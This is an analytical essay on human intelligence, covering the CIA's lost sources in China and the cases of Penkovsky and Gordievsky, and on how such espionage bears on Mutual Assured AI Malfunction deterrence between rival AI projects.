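The timing fits the theory of a traitor, since the Chinese officers approached Lee in the year the reports began to dry up. But he pleaded guilty only to conspiracy, in May 2019, and told the FBI that he had considered handing over the document but never did. The indictment does not allege that he gave China any sensitive information, according to KPBS's *Ex-CIA Officer Sentenced To 19 Years For Conspiracy To Spy For China* (2019). At his sentencing, prosecutors said that China had paid him more than $840,000 and that he had probably told it everything he knew. His lawyers replied that the government had never proved where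 the money came from or that he had delivered anything, as Associated Press' *Ex-CIA officer Jerry Chun Shing Lee gets 19 years in prison* reports. The court sentenced him to 19 years for agreeing to spy for China, but his conviction does not establish that he betrayed any of the people who died.

Lee's notebooks show that he knew some names, which weakens the view of Foreign Policy's informants that the CIA guards sources' identities too tightly for him to have known who the lost ones were. The names were old, and his own work could not have told him about anyone new after 2007. But even one old name could have done a lot of damage. Once Chinese officers had identified a source, they could watch the source meet his case officer and then look for the case officer's other contacts.

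### The communication system

The CIA often gives a new source a temporary online system for sending messages, in case the source turns out to be a double agent. Vetted sources use the main system, which a traitor on the temporary one is not supposed to reach. This separation failed in China. The FBI and the NSA tested the temporary system and found that an expert with access to it could also get into the main one. Foreign Policy reports that American forces had first used the main system in Middle Eastern war zones, where nobody watched internet traffic as closely as China does.

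This would explain the speed and accuracy of the arrests better than Lee does. The MSS was "always pulling in the right people", one official said. It doesn't explain everything, because some of the sources the MSS identified were not active users of the system, and the gap between the two systems may have existed for only a few months. No one has established how the Chinese got in. They may have run a double agent, noticed odd traffic, or seized the computer of a source Lee had named, in which case both explanations would be true.

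The best evidence that the communications were at fault comes from Iran, where Lee's knowledge of China would have been of little use. According to the National Security Archive (2018), Yahoo News reported that the failure began in Iran and potentially compromised close to 70% of the CIA's operations worldwide. Iran executed some of the sources and imprisoned others. John Reidy, a CIA contractor, had reported the weakness years before, but the agency did not act. It dismissed him in 2011, after he arranged to testify to Congress.

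Hosseini, an Iranian informant who spent years in prison, had wondered whether the CIA had betrayed him, because his interrogators seemed to know everything already. Asharq Al-Awsat's *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, blames a faulty communication system instead. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab then examined the disguised website he had used, and from it they found 885 sites that they confidently attribute to the CIA, aimed at 36 or more countries. Their *Statement on the fatal flaws* (2022) concludes that a motivated amateur who knew a single site could probably have mapped the whole network while it was running.

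Citizen Lab's work makes it plausible that one captured source could have exposed people he had never met, though it does not prove that the MSS found its targets this way. Foreign Policy also reports that the CIA had "strong indications" that China passed its findings to Russia, where several sources broke off contact at about the same time.

### What Washington stopped knowing

The losses significantly reduced American intelligence on internal Chinese politics, according to RANE's *Why the U.S. Spooked China* (2017). The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that the exposed sources included former high-ranking Communist Party officials. The United States lost them just as Xi Jinping was rising to power, when it had most reason to find out what he wanted. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a former senior intelligence official told the Journal, more than ten years after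 the first arrests, that Washington had "no real insight" into the plans and intentions of China's leaders.

Other intelligence collection continued. Intercepted calls and messages contribute to at least 60% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, calls open sources the usual basis for assessing what Chinese leaders intend. But neither had filled the gap, according to the former official who spoke to the Journal. He may have overstated it, since former officials don't see everything the agency collects.

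Some of the missing electronic intelligence may also have depended on human sources. A former senior official told the Washington Post that some of the CIA's best recruits have no idea what Xi thinks but work in communications departments and give the NSA access to important computer systems. In a Chinese embassy, the CIA would therefore most like to recruit the code clerk. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be a system administrator who has never read a safety report. If counterintelligence caught that person, the agency that recruited them could lose access to the laboratory's messages as well as an informant.

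### Rebuilding and the recruitment videos

After the losses, CIA officers in China went back to older methods, including secret in-person meetings. The agency also looked abroad for Chinese officials to recruit. "We can't get to them in Beijing, but can in Djibouti," a former official says in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. Chinese services learned to use stolen data to identify the recruiting officers. China's exit controls now make it even harder to meet its leading AI researchers abroad.

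In July 2023, William Burns, then the CIA's director, was asked whether the agency had recovered in China. He answered, "We've made progress", according to the transcript of the CIA's *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023). His successor, John Ratcliffe, told senators in January 2025 that human intelligence worldwide "isn't where it needs to be". One former official said that the number of new agents recruited had fallen by a double-digit percentage since 2019. In May 2025, a senior intelligence official told the Washington Post that human collection on China "has greatly improved". Nobody has published a figure, and a great improvement from almost nothing could still leave the CIA with very little human collection there.

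The agency has meanwhile begun to advertise for sources. In October 2024 it posted instructions in Mandarin, Farsi and Korean on how to contact it safely. On 1 May 2025 it released two videos in Mandarin, one about the gap between party elites and ordinary workers and the other about officials who suddenly disappear. A third followed on 12 February 2026. It shows a fictional military officer who decides that his leaders protect only themselves and contacts the CIA from his car. The accompanying text also appeals to people who work in science or advanced technology, as AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026) reports, and that would include AI researchers.

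CIA officials say that similar videos for Russians, first released in 2023, led people to contact the agency. For the videos aimed at China, they have claimed only that people there have watched them. Many Chinese people found the appeals unattractive even though they share the worries depicted, according to Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025). That is weak evidence about the videos' effect, because anyone tempted would be unlikely to say so on Chinese social media.

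The MSS replied on 25 June 2025, calling the campaign "farcical" and evidence of the CIA's "baffling incompetence", according to *State security ministry denounces CIA's recruitment of 'Chinese spies'* (Li, 2025). The statement also accused the agency of exaggerating the threat from China to protect its budget, the journalist Dang reports. Potential volunteers would probably remember these insults for less time than an arrest the ministry had publicised in April, before the videos came out. A government employee had emailed a foreign intelligence service and sold it secrets, and the authorities caught her before she could leave the country (CP24, 2025).

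In September 2026 China's commerce ministry condemned remarks by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) summarises him as claiming that Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology are legitimate targets. The ministry said China had "ample means" to respond, including the Counter-Espionage Law. Engineers at those firms will also have read this warning to Washington.

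### Years to recruit, months to fall behind

The last of the CIA's sources in China were disappearing in the autumn of 2012, around the time that researchers released AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the modern AI boom. The agency has therefore been rebuilding its network there for as long as the boom has lasted.

A service watching AI laboratories has much less time. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives estimates of three to seven months for how far open Chinese models trail the best American ones. This gap is between countries rather than successive models, but it is a fair measure of how much time matters in this race. If a service needs three years to recruit someone and wait for him to reach a useful job, that is five to 12 times as long as the gap. The two years in which the CIA's network vanished are three to eight times as long.

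With a lead time of three years, a case officer who wanted a source at DeepSeek before it released R1 in January 2025 would have had to start in January 2022, before Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023. The officer could only have recruited a promising student or engineer and hoped that DeepSeek would hire him.

Volunteers shorten the wait, which is a good reason to make videos. But spending a few months checking a volunteer's story could use up an entire three-month lead.

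### Why sources disappear together

A network would shrink slowly if each source's risk of arrest were independent of the others'. For example, if 20 such sources each had a 10% chance of arrest per year, each would have a 19% chance of arrest over two years (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). The service should then expect to lose about four, and the chance of losing ten or more would be about 0.2%.

Now suppose the sources share a communication system, and the only danger is a 10% chance each year that the other side breaks into it and finds them all. The expected loss is the same, about four sources in two years, but there is a 19% chance of losing all 20. A service with a single source would have the same chance of ending up with none. The other 19 bring in more information while the system lasts, but they don't make it less likely that the service loses every source.

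Four separate systems with five sources each would cut the chance of losing everyone to about 0.1% (0.19⁴ ≈ 0.0013). This works only if nobody can get from one system to another, which the CIA wrongly believed of its two systems in China. Separate systems also cost more to build and maintain, and a service short of money or experts will be tempted to reuse a system that worked elsewhere.

Files can link people in the same way. In February 2025 the CIA sent the government's personnel office an unclassified email listing the first name and last initial of everyone it had hired in the previous two years, many of them to work on China. A former official told the Washington Post that the lapse affected "the entire junior officer cadre" and that many had their assignments put on hold. No source had betrayed them, and most had probably made no mistake.

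Sources in the same laboratory share some risks whatever their intelligence service does. The same security team watches all of them, and if it learns what gave one away, it can search for the same sign among several thousand colleagues in an afternoon. Susan Miller, a former CIA station chief, would rather have one good agent than 20 mediocre ones, because mediocre agents attract attention and may go to prison for something inconsequential. In a laboratory, that attention also endangers a good agent who works near them.

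### Silence from a network

An intelligence service that has lost its sources may not know it yet. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has started a secret training run, and that a working network would report such a run 80% of the time. If no report arrives, the government should lower its estimate to about 5%. But if there is a 50% chance that counterintelligence has already destroyed the network, the lack of a report should lower the estimate only to 13%. A government that settled on 5% could easily miss a run it had threatened to stop.

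The CIA noticed a problem in 2010 because the good reports it had been receiving regularly became scarce. If an insider makes contact only when something alarming happens, silence wouldn't show that he had been lost, since he is normally silent for months. A service would do better to ask for routine news on a schedule, such as how many chips the laboratory used last month, though every extra message gives the security team another chance to catch the sender.

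Even regular reports are reassuring only while the source is writing them freely. According to Foreign Policy, China killed the sources it caught, and their colleagues learned from the courtyard shooting that it had found one. A more patient service could keep the arrest secret and force the prisoner to keep reporting that the laboratory was planning nothing large.

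## Penkovsky, Gordievsky and knowledge of an adversary's weakness and fear

Two Soviet officers are the standard examples of what a government loses when it loses its human sources. In 1961 and 1962 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), told the CIA and British intelligence that the Soviet long-range missile force was much weaker than Soviet leaders claimed. Two decades later Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for the British, reported that the Soviet leadership was worried about an American nuclear attack.

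A rival's private weakness is one that its leaders know about and hide, such as a missile that fails its tests. A satellite can photograph the launcher, but the picture looks the same whether or not the missile works. Sincere fear is the leaders' real belief that the other side may attack. Leaders can also fake fear to win sympathy abroad or bigger budgets at home, and their speeches sound much the same either way.

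A rival's weakness and fear both matter to a government deciding whether to threaten or reassure it. Knowing about a weakness can keep the government from giving in to a bluff or building weapons it doesn't need, though it may also tempt the government to push too hard. A threat may restrain a confident rival, but a rival that already expects an attack may respond by striking first. Reassurance would calm that frightened rival, but a rival that was only pretending to be afraid would learn that pretending works.

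### Penkovsky's manuals and the missiles in Cuba

The CIA almost missed Penkovsky. When he first tried to make contact in the summer of 1960, it had almost no Moscow station and nobody there to listen to him, according to Weiner's *The spy who loved us*. He finally met a joint British and American team in London in April 1961. Over the next year and a half he photographed thousands of pages of secret documents, including missile manuals and articles that Soviet officers had written for each other. The CIA (1972) was still using the photographs ten years later. Soviet naval weapons took an average of about ten years to develop, so a system that officers were discussing in 1961 might not appear until the end of the decade.

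The manuals helped the CIA in October 1962, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba. Penkovsky had supplied the manual for the R-12, a medium-range missile that NATO called the SS-4. It described the equipment at a field site and the steps the crew had to complete before firing. Analysts could compare these with the trailers, tents and cables in the photographs and estimate how soon the missiles would be ready. President Kennedy asked about this at his first briefing because it affected whether he had hours or days to decide what to do.

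The photographs would have revealed the missiles without Penkovsky, and Heitchue (2022) credits the U-2 with finding them. Penkovsky could describe how a missile regiment worked, but he had given no warning of the plan to send missiles to Cuba. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, says in SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Penkovsky knew nothing of Khrushchev's intentions and was in no position to know.

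He could not help during the crisis itself either. The KGB arrested him on 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the discovery on television. According to Weapons and Warfare, CIA headquarters did not learn until 2 November that he was probably lost. Khrushchev had by then agreed to withdraw the missiles. The Soviet authorities executed Penkovsky the following May.

### Who closed the missile gap

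Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Penkovsky told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet missile programme was in difficulty.

Penkovsky's word was not enough to change the official figures. In June 1961, after his first meetings in London, the US intelligence estimate still put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 50 to 100, when the true number was about four. In September the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, mainly because new satellite photographs covered much of the area where the other launchers would have been and did not show them.

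Satellites therefore deserve most of the credit for the lower estimate. It would probably have fallen that autumn even without Penkovsky, but without the photographs analysts would have had to weigh one disgruntled colonel's word against years of contrary assumptions. Penkovsky could, however, explain why the count was low, which the photographs could not. This mattered because the number was unlikely to jump in the next few months if the first Soviet missile was a poor weapon, but the Soviet Union might have caught up quickly if it had merely chosen to wait.

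Penkovsky's effect on Kennedy's choices is harder to separate from that of the photographs, because Kennedy had both. In October 1961, during the dispute over Berlin, the administration had a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announce that American nuclear forces were superior. Khrushchev learned from the speech that his bluff had failed. The following spring he decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, a quick way to reach American cities with weapons he already had. Historians disagree about whether he cared more about the missile balance or about protecting Cuba from invasion. To the extent that he was acting on the missile balance, the United States had given him a reason to take a greater risk by exposing Soviet weakness.

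### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and that the KGB and the GRU would look for signs of it together. The search was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, links the operation to the memory of June 1941, when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings and the German invasion caught his army unprepared.

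Gordievsky began spying for Britain in 1974, while posted in Denmark. He arrived at the KGB's London station in June 1982 and could soon show the British that Moscow was asking officers to watch for lights burning late in government offices, large-scale slaughter of cattle and a rise in the price paid to blood donors. British blood donors are not paid, so the last sign could not have appeared. According to Fischer, these odd choices had a precedent, because Soviet military intelligence had once tracked the price of mutton in occupied Europe. It reasoned that a German army preparing for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and that slaughtering the sheep would flood the market with meat, but Hitler ordered no coats because he expected to win before winter.

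RYAN also had a computer model, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model used 40,000 weighted pieces of data to score Soviet military, economic and political power against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the score was down to 45. The Board also reported a claim, from a redacted source, that Moscow would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40. But it found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had made any plan based on the score.

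The model shows why a government should want to know about both an adversary's weakness and its fear. Soviet leaders were afraid largely because they thought they were falling behind. An American official who knew only that they were falling behind might have concluded that it was time to press harder.

### How the reporting rules produced alarm

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a standing order to look for preparations for an attack. The stations had to report every two weeks, even if they found nothing new. Gordievsky later said that officers also had to pass on alarming information even when they did not believe it.

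None of the London officers who worked on RYAN thought an attack was near. The Advisory Board recounts that two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken and that the station might be partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy the demand for them. Headquarters received the reports but not the officers' doubts. Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, wrote that RYAN material went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

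An invented example shows how such rules can mislead. Suppose that a station watches 20 signs, each with a 5% chance of looking abnormal in any fortnight for innocent reasons. It will have something alarming to report in 64% of fortnights (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Suppose also that headquarters initially puts the chance of an attack at one in 10,000 and assumes that each alarming report is twice as likely if an attack is coming. Ten such reports would raise its estimate to about 9%, and 20 would raise it to 99%. But if the stations would have sent the same reports in peacetime, the estimate should stay at one in 10,000.

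It is less clear how far Moscow's leaders went down this path. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB housed it in a research institute, and Warsaw Pact services did not settle its list of 292 signs until 1986. A month before the supposed crisis, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. That counterpart, Markus Wolf, considered RYAN a waste of time. Officers can send frightening reports to an unfinished system, but leaders are less likely to start a war over them.

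### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, a conventional war in Europe escalated to chemical and then nuclear weapons.

Gordievsky said that on the night of 8 or 9 November, during the exercise, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram. It wrongly reported that American bases were on alert and suggested several explanations, including the recent bombing of a US Marine barracks in Lebanon and the start of a countdown to a surprise attack.

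Soviet forces did take unusual steps. The National Security Archive has posted an account by Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. On 2 November Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and ready it for takeoff within 30 minutes. If the order applied to the whole force, it covered at least 108 aircraft. Perroots advised his commander to watch and wait instead of raising the American alert level. A month later he learned from another intercept that Soviet air units in Poland had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was no longer certain what advice he would have given had he known this at the time.

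### How near the exercise came to causing a war

The Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the Soviet leaders' fear had been genuine. It thought the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Its members had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They were scathing about two 1984 estimates in which US intelligence analysts had declared that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, while admitting that they knew little about those leaders' thinking.

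Miles went to archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries, which the board could not do, and found little sign of panic:

- The East German defence minister had told his country's leader in September that the exercise would run much as in previous years.
- At its first two meetings after the exercise, the Politburo mostly discussed domestic business.
- The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which would have been the worst possible moment to relax.
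- When a satellite wrongly reported an American missile launch that September, the General Staff immediately accepted the duty officer's judgement that it was a false alarm.

Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO, also reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war.

Most accounts of a near-war go back to Gordievsky's memory of one telegram. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time don't recall it. Gordievsky did not know about the air alert, so he could not have exaggerated it, but he also could not connect it with what he had read in London.

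The dates of the exercise are also disputed. Perroots remembered it starting on 3 November, and an American intercept report dated it from 2 to 11 November. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force after-action report to dispute the longer dates, and Miles puts the exercise between 7 and 11 November. If Miles is right, the aircraft in East Germany went on alert five days before it began. The alert may have been a precaution against the exercise, but it cannot have been a response to anything that happened in it.

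Miles has the better case, that the Kremlin did not expect an attack that November. His evidence has gaps, since the KGB's own archives are mostly closed and retired Soviet generals may not like to admit they were frightened. But the Advisory Board had almost no Soviet evidence about the Politburo, and recommended that the government interview Soviet officials. A longer-term fear is well supported. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He expected them to build up enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting.

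The danger depended on military commanders as well as the Politburo. If Perroots had recommended a matching alert, Soviet commanders would have seen American aircraft arming while NATO rehearsed a nuclear war, and might have responded with a further alert. Perroots had no guidance from Washington about what the Soviet measures might mean.

The board's advice on how to write estimates is also sound, even if its history is wrong. It wanted analysts to give each explanation two weights, one for how likely it is and one for how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a rival's fear is real, but ignoring a real fear would do 50 times as much harm as reassuring a rival that was pretending. If we count the harm of needless reassurance as 1, the expected harm is 5 (0.1 × 50) from ignoring the fear and 0.9 (0.9 × 1) from offering reassurance. A government could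 therefore sensibly choose to reassure a rival even if it thought the fear was probably propaganda.

### What Gordievsky's reports changed in Washington

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, received Gordievsky's reports from British intelligence. Fischer writes that she apparently took the warning to President Reagan, hoping that he would moderate his language. She was already publicly calling for a more accommodating policy on 29 September 1983, before the Able Archer exercise, so the exercise cannot have convinced her of the need for one.

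American officials were much harder to persuade. Before the British ambassador raised the matter at the State Department in 1984, an officer in its intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical briefing, which the officer said was meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected the British of using the reports to delay the deployment of new US missiles in Europe. Some officials in Britain's defence ministry doubted the reports too. In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum on Soviet war preparations. Reagan called the events in it "really scary", according to Robert McFarlane, then his national security adviser.

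By then Reagan had already softened his tone. He gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. McFarlane said in 1988 that the speech was part of a long-planned shift from rebuilding American strength to negotiating, and denied that Gordievsky had caused it. McFarlane was defending a policy he had helped to make, but the 1984 election also gave Reagan a reason to sound less warlike, and Fischer thinks the election probably mattered more than Gordievsky.

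Reagan's words show him interested but undecided. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that somebody ought to tell them no one intended one. In March, two months after his speech, he was still asking his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or it was all propaganda, according to the National Security Archive. Gordievsky probably strengthened an inclination Reagan already had. Gordievsky gave a much fuller account, with documents, after he escaped to Britain in 1985, but the first American officials received it only a month before Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader.

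### The argument from the two cases

People who cite Penkovsky and Gordievsky in favour of spying usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Leaders hide their weaknesses and their fears.
2. Some insiders know about them.
3. The government that receives an insider's report believes it.
4. That government then adopts a better policy.

Khrushchev certainly hid his weakness, but the Soviet leaders of 1983 expressed their fear openly, holding mass rallies and broadcasting warnings of war several times a day. Outsiders couldn't tell whether they meant it. Gordievsky's orders were useful because the KGB had not written them for a Western audience, though one American expert told him that even RYAN was a deception. The premise therefore needs amending in the case of fear, where the secret is often whether the fear is sincere.

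Insiders know only what reaches them through their work. Penkovsky knew about missiles but not about Cuba. Gordievsky knew what Moscow was ordering its officers to look for. Those orders are good evidence that somebody senior was worried, but Gordievsky had never discussed them with the Politburo, and he suspected that the RYAN scare was partly an internal political ploy.

In both cases, the weakest step was getting analysts to believe the source. American analysts moved their estimates towards Penkovsky's view only after satellites had photographed the launch sites, and they never fully accepted Gordievsky's view while he was in London. They could check a claim of weakness by counting launchers, but they had no similar way to check a claim about what Andropov felt. Many of them also knew that the United States was not planning an attack and found it hard to imagine that anyone thought otherwise.

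The evidence supports the last premise a little better. Penkovsky's manuals gave Kennedy useful information when he needed it, which is the clearest benefit in either case. On the larger questions, both men's reporting supported changes that had other causes. Better knowledge also did not guarantee a better outcome, if the Gilpatric speech helped push Khrushchev towards putting missiles in Cuba.

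### What would correspond in an AI laboratory

No public case involves a spy who reported hidden weakness or sincere fear from an AI laboratory, so any parallel is inference.

The closest AI equivalent to Khrushchev's exaggerated missile force would be a project that was secretly in trouble. A laboratory might tell investors and its government that a much stronger model was on schedule when its largest training run had failed twice. A rival that could see only a new data centre using a great deal of electricity might conclude that it was losing. An insider could easily correct that mistake by reporting the failures.

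A document might be even more useful, as the R-12 manual was. If it described the normal stages of the laboratory's training runs and how long each took, the rival could better interpret a sudden fall in power use. News of a failed run would go out of date quickly, though, because engineers can sometimes fix the problem in a few weeks.

The leaders of a laboratory, or the officials behind it, might also be racing out of fear that the other side was about to win. They would probably say so openly, as Soviet leaders did, and foreigners would discount it for similar reasons, because talk of a rival's lead helps a laboratory get money, chips and lighter regulation. Better evidence would come from decisions that required a real sacrifice and that the laboratory had not meant outsiders to see. An internal order to shorten a safety test, justified by an estimate of the rival's progress, would be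 hard to dismiss as publicity.

The person who could reveal such a fear might not work at a laboratory. Gordievsky learned of his leaders' worries from the questions they sent him, much as Farewell's documents revealed what Soviet industry lacked. Suppose a government ordered its intelligence officers to report every two weeks on signs that a foreign laboratory was about to automate its own research. They might watch for cancelled holidays, offices lit at midnight and researchers who had stopped publishing, all of which also happen before an ordinary product launch. The officers would know this, but the people reading the summaries might not. A source among the officers could reveal both what the leaders feared and how weak the evidence was.

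The other government would find it harder than Reagan did to reassure its rival. He could truthfully say that the United States had no intention of attacking, but a laboratory trying to build the world's best model can't truthfully say that it isn't trying to win. It could only say that it was further from winning than its rival believed, and a laboratory that was very close would have good reason to say the same.

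## What deterrence between AI rivals needs spies to see

A government that can't get convincing reassurance about a rival's AI project may threaten to sabotage it. That threat is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025. They named it after mutual assured destruction, which is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, states sabotage a project before it succeeds, so they have to judge what it is about to achieve, whereas a nuclear power has to recognise an attack that is already under way.

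### The premises that depend on spies

The argument has seven premises, four of which need inside information:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger.
2. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish.
3. They know that the project exists (needs inside information).
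4. They can tell it apart from ordinary AI business (needs inside information).
5. They can tell that it is near a dangerous threshold while there is still time to act (needs inside information).
6. They can do it serious damage.
7. The state behind the project knows that they are watching and expects them to act (needs inside information).

If all seven hold, a bid for dominance would fail, and a sensible government would not start one.

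Satellites can find most large data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that the buildings would be hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. But a secret project could use a company's ordinary data centres under a dull internal name. An infrastructure engineer might notice that 50,000 chips had gone to a team nobody could identify, and an intruder could find the same allocation in the software that assigns the chips.

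MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Laboratories already use AI to help with research, and from outside the two look much alike. Stolen logs could show how many changes to the training process a person had approved, and a source on the team could say whether that person still understood them. Even with this evidence, the boundary between assisted research and recursion is unclear. Anthropic has tested how far Model 2 can replace its researchers, but it is hard to say what score would justify an attack.

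Spies could obtain test results and the laboratory's internal timetable, which would help show how close the rival is to the threshold, but they could not obtain the date the rival will reach it, which remains unknown.

An engineer could say little about whether the rival's leaders believe anyone is watching them. A source in the rival's counterintelligence service would know which leaks the service suspected and what it had told the leaders. A hacker might find the service's warnings in official email.

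### Arnold's four objections

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that the United States and China would often get these judgements wrong. In his examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead, or they fail to detect a powerful new model design and do nothing.

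Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards mistaken attacks in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem. But they also claim that MAIM would make the race more stable, which would be true only if states could see each other's projects fairly well, or at least admitted when they couldn't.

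Arnold objects that states will measure a rival's progress by computing power, chips and data centres because these are easy to count. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, as the surprise over DeepSeek suggested. The defenders reply that frontier development still takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hardware on that scale helps a state find a project but not judge how far it has got. The objection is partly an argument for more spying, because satellite images don't reveal algorithms.

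He also worries that a breakthrough might be over before a rival had understood it. In the fastest scenarios, the leap to superintelligence takes days or less. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. But that is enough only if a state already has its spies in place. Suppose the process takes six months, an insider can report only once a month, analysts need six weeks to check what he says, and leaders argue about it for another six. The state may then have as little as two months left to act.

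Decentralisation makes spying harder because there are more laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States, some with several sites. He still thinks China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American security is lax while Chinese firms work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist and may arrive too late. The defenders of deterrence have the stronger argument on hardware for now, because the largest training runs still need very large data centres, but they have no comparable answer to the imbalance between the two countries.

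The last objection is that espionage can itself cause a crisis. An intruder who measures a rival's progress can also steal the means of catching up, and Arnold doubts that either side would accept this risk in exchange for stability. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, so MAIM would not be the cause of the spying. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, says that stealing model weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides.

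US officials don't talk about Chinese spying that way. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about Chinese distillation of American models, calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). These complaints are about copying, but a government that tries to keep out every thief will also keep out observers.

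### Red lines that are hard to see from abroad

Within days of MAIM's publication, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that it would be very hard to know when a rival's project had reached the critical moment. They expected each side to examine the other's work with something close to paranoia, and the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that he finds it hard to imagine intelligence on AI reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there may be no single moment for a spy to report.

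Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a laboratory enlarges its training runs a little at a time and no single increase looks like a reason to attack. They also doubt that a foreign government could judge how dangerous a system was, even if the laboratory developed it in the open.

The defenders have a decent reply to the complaint about precision. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying what would count, and no rival has seemed eager to test the threshold. States could start with a vague red line, refine it in talks and use small acts of sabotage to show where it lies. But the example doesn't resolve the complaint about visibility, because everybody would notice within minutes if an attack shut down the American power grid, whereas a laboratory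 could hand its research over to AI without anyone outside noticing.

Secrecy isn't a clear signal of intent either, because a laboratory that had just found a recorder behind a television would tighten its security whatever it was building. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, would treat a rival that hardened its project and ignored growing pressure for transparency as having confirmed its belligerent intentions.

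MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute deeply worried about superintelligence, identifies a circular argument. MAIM's proponents say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on espionage alone. But the state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and develop into verification later. That makes spies most important at the start, when a mistake could ruin any chance of a later agreement. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at activities outsiders can monitor, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This would require far fewer spies, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

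Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts a 70% probability on China expecting an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. It gives 60% to China then delaying American AI by at least six months, and another 60% to the United States backing down, for a combined probability of about 25%. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American laboratories closely, but points out that tracking a technology is easier than predicting its effects, and that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Even if better spying made China certain to recognise the danger, the combined probability would rise only to 36%, because MAIM could still fail if China feared a war or the United States refused to yield.

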